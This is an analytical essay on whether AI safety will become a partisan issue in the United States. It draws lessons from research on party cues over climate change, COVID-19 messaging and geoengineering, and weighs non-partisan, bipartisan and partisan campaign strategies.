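Merkley and Stecula argue that Democratic politicians unintentionally played a large part in turning Republicans against climate science, along with the fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks that are commonly blamed. A Republican who keeps hearing Democrats warn about warming may conclude that it is a Democratic issue. Political scientists call this an out-group cue. According to The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, Republicans heard about the dangers of climate change overwhelmingly from political figures whose party and ideology they opposed.

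To test the idea, Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism, with quarterly figures from 2001 to 2014 and yearly figures starting in 1986. They used software to track news coverage over the same period, including messages from each party's leaders. Changes in skepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with party leaders' messages, especially those from Democrats. Because polls and news coverage can change together for other reasons, they also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans.

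The experiment makes a causal explanation more credible, but it can't show how much of the long-run change Democratic leaders caused. Its participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and may differ from ordinary voters. The research also doesn't show that Democrats should have kept quiet. If they had, fewer Republicans might have turned against climate policy, but there might also have been less climate policy.

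Leaders' messages don't explain every dispute over science. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. The amount of political news conservatives received was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their rejection of evolution. Tesler also found that opinion on warming varied with the amount of ideological messaging over time, between countries and in an experiment.

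Party leaders seem more able to shape opinion on AI safety and climate change than on evolution, because few people grew up with a view on testing frontier models. Opinions about domestic surveillance may be firmer, because people can base them on older beliefs about privacy and government power.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay arguing for strict non-partisanship, explains the partisan divide over climate change differently. It attributes the divide to industries that stood to lose money and spent heavily to label the cause left-wing, solutions that resembled what the left already wanted, and activists who kept taking up unrelated causes. The essay offers no data on how much the activists' other causes mattered, so this part of the explanation is the least certain. The two explanations also lead to different advice. In Merkley and Stecula's account, a large part of the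 problem is Democratic politicians' agreement with the cause, which an AI safety group can't prevent even if it stops its staff from posting about housing policy.

### COVID-19 in the United States and Canada

Democrats and Republicans in Congress were already talking about COVID-19 differently before most Americans had felt its effects. Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020), in *Elusive consensus*, studied tweets by members of Congress at the start of the pandemic. They measured division by how accurately a statistical model could identify the author's party from a tweet's text and date alone. This is close to a direct test of non-partisan wording, because the model would have done little better than guessing if the parties had written alike.

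The difference peaked in mid-February 2020, weeks after the first confirmed US case, and continued into March. Democrats tweeted about the crisis more often and stressed threats to public health and workers, while Republicans emphasized China and businesses more. *Partisan Differences in Twitter Language Among US Legislators During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which covers more than 300,000 tweets from January to October, finds a similar pattern. Democrats typically tweeted more about racial disparities in care and testing, and Republicans more about vaccine development and hospital equipment.

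All of these themes are consistent with believing the virus was dangerous. Each party connected the virus to things it already cared about. The same is happening with AI, where Republicans put more weight on competition with China and Democrats on environmental harm.

Democratic and Republican voters at first agreed on how to respond to COVID-19. In March 2020, according to *Endorsements vs. information*, 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of canceling large gatherings, and similar shares approved of restricting travel. By the fall, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, a smaller share than among Democrats. *Political Identity Over Personal Impact* cites two polls that already showed a gap in May. In one, 92% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans opposed reopening the economy immediately. In the other, 97% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were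 significantly worried about the virus.

Leaders diverged before these wide gaps appeared among voters, which fits the theory that voters take cues from party leaders. But the burden of the policies had also grown. By May, people had lived through weeks of closures and job losses, and Republicans may have weighed that burden differently from Democrats even without cues from their leaders. Green and colleagues show that the politicians' messages corresponded with a divide among the public, but they don't show that the messages caused all of it.

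Canada shows that COVID-19 did not have to divide parties. Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020), in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, collected 33,142 tweets from 292 members of Parliament and read all 1,260 that mentioned COVID-19. Members of all three main national parties recommended social distancing and hygiene in roughly equal proportions, and none of the tweets called concern about the virus exaggerated.

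The researchers also surveyed 2,499 Canadians from April 2 to 6. After accounting for ideology and demographics, they found that supporters of the three parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or in how much they practiced social distancing. But the most consistently left-wing Canadians rated the seriousness of COVID-19 at 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the most consistently right-wing rated it at 0.71. Conservative politicians could therefore have turned this disagreement into a party issue, but at that point they hadn't.

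The Canadian evidence covers only the first weeks of the pandemic. A March poll of Americans on large gatherings would also have suggested a lasting consensus. Merkley and colleagues warned that Canada's parties would have to stay united as economic costs rose.

The proposed ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is the closest American example of a technical AI safety rule that hasn't divided the parties. No administration has asked to do what it forbids. That sets it apart from a limit on autonomous weapons, since the ban is no more scientific and also concerns a major issue. In Canada, leaders of every main party wanted people to stay home during the pandemic. Idaho's law on courtroom risk software passed after its sponsor made it less demanding and gained an ally in the bail industry. In all three cases, agreement depended on what leaders and organized groups wanted. Anthropic's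 limits met opposition once the Pentagon decided it wanted unrestricted use.

### Matched messages and messengers from the same party

Campaigners often try to win over skeptics by appealing to values the skeptics already hold. A group might tell conservatives that AI limits protect them from government power, and progressives that the same limits protect minorities from discrimination. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* tests a similar approach on 2,123 registered voters, in messages about an unfamiliar technology for cooling the planet.

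The researchers expected Republicans to like geoengineering more when a message presented it as a substitute for cutting emissions, because it would then be a technological fix that avoided regulation. They expected Democrats to prefer a message that presented it as a complement to emissions cuts. Republicans' support and trust were about the same whichever message they read. Democrats trusted the messenger somewhat less after reading the substitute message (4.83 out of 10, compared with 5.22 for the complement message), but their support for the technology barely changed.

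The messenger's party made more difference. The messengers were researchers and podcasters, each described as a Democrat or a Republican.

| Rating, from 0 to 10 | Messenger from the other party | Messenger from own party | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans' trust in the messenger | 3.04 | 4.07 | 1.03 |
| Republicans' support for geoengineering | 3.48 | 3.85 | 0.37 |
| Democrats' trust in the messenger | 4.51 | 5.77 | 1.26 |
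| Democrats' support for geoengineering | 5.54 | 5.95 | 0.41 |

Trust rose about three times as much as support did. Republicans stayed well below the middle of the scale even when a fellow Republican made the case, so a messenger from their own party earns more trust but doesn't necessarily persuade them.

Matching messengers to audiences raises support in both parties but leaves them about as far apart as when each hears from the other side. If each party hears from its own side, support is 5.95 among Democrats and 3.85 among Republicans, a difference of 2.10. If each hears from the other side, the difference is 2.06. The difference falls to 1.69 if everyone hears from a Republican and rises to 2.47 if everyone hears from a Democrat. A campaign that can use only one prominent messenger and wants to keep the parties close together should therefore choose one from the more skeptical party.

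Climate policy was already partisan, which may have made the messages less effective. Different messages might also do better. In the experiments on opposing party leaders, arguments kept their effect even when people knew that Trump or Biden disagreed. One message Rand describes, shown to some Trump voters, argued against waterboarding terrorism suspects by citing a 2014 Senate report that such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. A practical argument about reliability might therefore work better against a president's opposition than a slogan chosen to sound conservative, though it may offset only part of that opposition's effect.

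### Experts and joint endorsements

The ten COVID-19 experiments in *Endorsements vs. information* show that experts and plain information can move both parties in the same direction. The researchers asked people whether they would get a vaccine or booster, or what they thought about mask rules. The table shows how much each message changed the share of people who gave the answer it encouraged.

| Message | Who answered | Average effect | Did the effect differ by party? |
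|---|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses a vaccine, October 2020 | All adults | Down 9.2 points | Yes: Democrats fell, strong Republicans rose |
| Anthony Fauci endorses it, October 2020 | All adults | Up 5.5 points | No clear difference |
| Biden endorses it, spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | Down 9.7 points | No clear difference |
| Federal health guidance on masks, June 2021 | All adults | Up 6 points | No clear difference |
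| Federal health guidance on masks, September 2021 | All adults | Up 1.5 points | No clear difference |
| Booster information, fall 2022 | Vaccinated adults without a booster | Up more than 8 points | No clear difference |

When people read that both Trump and Fauci, then a leading government scientist, endorsed the vaccine, the negative effect of Trump's endorsement alone disappeared, and so did the split between the parties.

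Experts can lose this advantage. In a spring 2021 experiment, after Trump had turned on Fauci, Fauci's endorsement had no clear effect, and the estimate was slightly negative. The comparison with the earlier result is imperfect because the later experiment included only people who were still unvaccinated, and they may have distrusted Fauci all along. But the result is a warning for AI safety researchers, who are now useful to campaigners partly because most voters don't associate them with a party.

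Readers should also be cautious about the word "No" in the last column, because in two of the five information experiments the researchers could not rule out a 10-point difference between Democrats and Republicans. All the experiments measured what people said they would do, and some of the informational messages had no effect on anyone.

Endorsement by both parties also appears to help. Flores, Cole and colleagues surveyed 12,955 people in seven countries for *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, participants judged pandemic plans, one with stricter limits and another that put more weight on economic recovery. The researchers told them that liberal leaders, conservative leaders, a coalition of both, or non-partisan scientists supported the plan, using the names of real politicians from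 each country. People supported the same policies more when a coalition or scientists backed them than when one side's politicians did. The researchers repeated the design in the United States with plans for distributing vaccines around the world.

For AI, this supports the common advice to find a Republican and a Democratic sponsor before introducing a bill. But the experiment showed participants a coalition that already existed, while campaigners have to build one, and the leaders whose endorsement would help most often have the strongest reasons to refuse. A bill with a single sponsor from the other party might also benefit less than a plan backed by well-known leaders of both parties, and Flores and colleagues did not test that weaker kind of coalition.

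### Will partisan allies turn the other party against AI safety?

Some AI safety advocates want their organizations to avoid all partisan allies and money. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* compares AI risk to an asteroid. If the astronomer who discovered it kept posting about zoning, people would doubt that the danger was real. The essay accepts that AI safety is political, since it involves laws and treaties, but recommends that organizations recruit champions in both parties, take no positions on unrelated subjects, and not endorse candidates, except perhaps over AI safety itself.

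The evidence from climate change and COVID-19 supports the worry behind this advice but also suggests that the advice won't be enough. Trump denounced Anthropic over a contract, and an organization that follows every rule in the essay can still ask for something a president opposes.

The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the fear of partisan allies is mostly misplaced. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), posted on November 30, Lovely argues that a politician who adopts a popular position gains support without making the position less popular, and that opponents then come under pressure to give way. Lovely cites tariffs and the federal immigration operation in Minneapolis, two unpopular policies on which Trump backed down during his second term after intense criticism from Democrats.

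These cases show that partisan criticism doesn't always harden a president's position, but they are much weaker evidence that it made Trump retreat. Share prices fell sharply after he announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, and he paused many of them within days, so investors may have influenced him more than Democrats did. Lovely acknowledges that it will be extremely hard to get Trump to do anything he thinks would hurt the stock market. Retreating on tariffs pleased investors, whereas a pause on frontier AI would probably alarm them.

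Lovely also chose cases in which Trump retreated. Measuring how often partisan pressure works would require a list of popular positions that Democrats championed, including those on which he didn't move. AI regulation might be on that list. About three in four Trump voters wanted strict rules or broad principles for AI in May 2026, but Trump still opposes strict regulation. He has accepted voluntary testing and outside audits, but that shift came after Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, so it is hard to credit Democrats.

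A president can also back down on a policy while voters become more divided over it. Trump could abandon a tariff, for example, while Republicans and Democrats moved further apart on trade. Lovely's cases cover only whether policy changed. That may be all that matters to someone who wants an emergency pause within two years, but anyone who wants a law to survive the next change of government also needs to know what happens to support in the other party.

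Lovely's other examples are closer to that question. Joe Biden's handling of the border was unpopular, and Republican attacks didn't push him toward a looser policy. When Bernie Sanders criticized Flock cameras, which police use to read license plates, many right-wing users reposted him, saying they disliked him but agreed. The reposts show how some conservatives react, and they fit the finding that people can dislike a messenger and still accept an argument. But people who lost interest in the issue because Sanders had raised it had no reason to post anything. Some libertarians on the right had also opposed surveillance long before Sanders spoke.

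The early months of COVID-19 are evidence against the idea that popularity protects a position. In March 2020, 84% of Republicans supported canceling large gatherings, about the same share that now supports human control of lethal force. Much of the agreement on COVID restrictions was gone within months. Data centers support Lovely's argument better. Democrats campaigned heavily against them in 2026, and voters in many places, evidently including Republicans, still rejected them. But people can see the costs of a nearby data center on their electricity bills, and they have no similar way to see the dangers of an untested model.

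Lovely says that groups rarely turn down a donor for also funding the other side, since corporations routinely fund both parties. The exceptions are famous partisans, such as George Soros on the left and Charles Koch on the right. The main AI super PACs did find candidates in both parties to support. But Lovely's argument doesn't address how opponents will use the donations. Trump has called Anthropic a "radical left" company, so a Republican candidate who benefits from its donations may face attacks that money from an obscure corporation wouldn't provoke.

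### Campaigning as Democrats or organizing in both parties

Malinowski wants Democrats to make AI safety their issue. In The Contrarian, he calls on them to write Anthropic's limits into law, along with rules on privacy, children's safety, copyright and work. If Republicans block these rules, he says, Democrats should campaign on them in the midterms and in 2028. He suggests a slogan accusing Republicans of wanting "soul-crushing, job-destroying, freedom-ending AI".

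His main argument is that safety rules are one of the few causes that unite Americans across party lines. But the slogan would lead Republican voters to see safe AI as a Democratic cause. Democrats might gain votes this way but, if Merkley and Stecula's account of climate change applies, slowly lose the Republican support that made the issue attractive. The wide range of subjects brings in parents, authors and workers, but it also gives each industry that dislikes one of the rules a reason to oppose the whole package.

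The strongest reason to try it anyway is that agreement among voters has produced few binding rules so far. Politicians have little to fear from ignoring an issue that nobody campaigns on. The 2026 midterms don't show whether Malinowski's strategy works, because Democrats won broadly for other reasons and their AI advertising was mostly about data centers. Trump can veto any AI law before 2029, so a campaign that wins Democratic seats but strengthens Republican opposition could delay the law it promises.

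One commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* makes a more radical proposal, that AI safety advocates should have joined the left, which already distrusts the AI companies. The commenter thinks people who avoided the left went to work for AI developers instead and helped them race. The essay's author replies that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, which is a poor basis for an alliance against AI that is too capable. The author adds that Republicans hold the presidency, and names Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis as Republicans who take AI's dangers seriously. The exchange shows that non-partisanship is itself contested, because people who consider the companies the main threat can see efforts to stay on good terms with a pro-industry administration as taking the industry's side.

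Separate organizations for each party are a compromise between these positions. Lovely supports funding partisan groups on the left and, for the same reasons, right-wing groups that focus on AI risk. This strategy has the best experimental support, since people trust messengers from their own party more. But in the geoengineering experiment, support rose by only about 0.4 points out of 10, and matching messengers to audiences did not bring the parties closer together.

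Giving each party a different argument for safety rules may also hide disagreement. Suppose one donor funds a conservative group that tells Republicans the rules will help the United States beat China, and a progressive group that tells Democrats the rules will rein in billionaires. Both audiences support "AI safety", but if a bill would delay the release of an American model, the conservative group's supporters may see it as helping China. The two groups would need to agree on a bill's text before making their separate cases for it. Opponents could also point out that the groups share a donor.

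Some advocates would rather keep AI out of the headlines and let members of both parties make quiet deals. The Senate Armed Services Committee's acceptance of a Democratic text behind closed doors supports this approach. But an agreement that gets little attention is safe only until someone powerful objects, and its supporters then have no voters who would defend it.

### The price of staying non-partisan

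Non-partisan groups tend to describe their aims so broadly that almost anyone can agree. *The Need for AI Safety Has Bipartisan Consensus at the Highest Ranks* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, is an extreme example. The group based its claim mainly on a speech by President Biden to the United Nations and on social media posts by Ivanka Trump, who held no office. Both expressed concern about AI, but the quoted remarks didn't commit either of them to a particular law. Less than four months later, Ivanka Trump's father, Donald Trump, became president and repealed Biden's order on AI testing.

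A demand for "human control" of weapons has a similar weakness. If advocates leave the phrase undefined, they keep their coalition together but don't tell legislators what to require, and the Pentagon can then accept the phrase and define it itself.

Keeping both parties' support can also mean accepting softer rules. The Senate's draft limits on autonomous weapons could win Republican acceptance partly because they left the military free to build and use such weapons. A modest rule that survives may still prevent more harm than a strict one that the next president repeals. The permissive Directive 3000.09 has been in force since 2012, while Biden's more demanding order on AI companies lasted 15 months. But a modest rule's survival matters little if it permits the use that worried its supporters.

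The hardest drawback to avoid is silence about contested uses of AI. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* separates "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing and treaties, from "hobby" politics, such as immigration and the Middle East. Military and surveillance uses of AI constantly involve both. For example, an immigration agency might want a model to combine purchased phone records, license-plate sightings and social media posts to find people it could deport. A safety group that objected would enter the fight over immigration, whatever its reasons, but if it said nothing, it would have accepted a form of mass surveillance in order to look neutral.

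A group concerned only with human extinction can decline to answer without contradicting itself. But it should then stop presenting limits on domestic surveillance as part of the same non-political cause, because it isn't willing to defend them when they become political.

Caution can also make it harder to mobilize people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests over superintelligence have drawn limited support partly because their demands are so hedged. Its example is the demand that company leaders commit to pausing if everyone else does, which is fair to each company but hard to explain in a slogan. Attacks on billionaire executives attract people who have never read about AI risk, and the article argues that the safety movement underestimates the legitimate frustration behind them. This kind of populism isn't necessarily tied to one party, and Hawley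 and Steve Bannon are examples on the right. But it antagonizes the companies, whose cooperation many safety groups still want.

An organization can reduce some of these problems by publishing, before an election, the specific uses of AI it will oppose under either party, and then applying that list to whoever wins. Supporters would know what they were supporting, and the organization would have a record to show if a president accused it of bias. The governing party might still turn against it. But if the organization had criticized the previous administration for the same thing, its defenders in the governing party could point to that criticism, which is better evidence of its motives than its own assurances.
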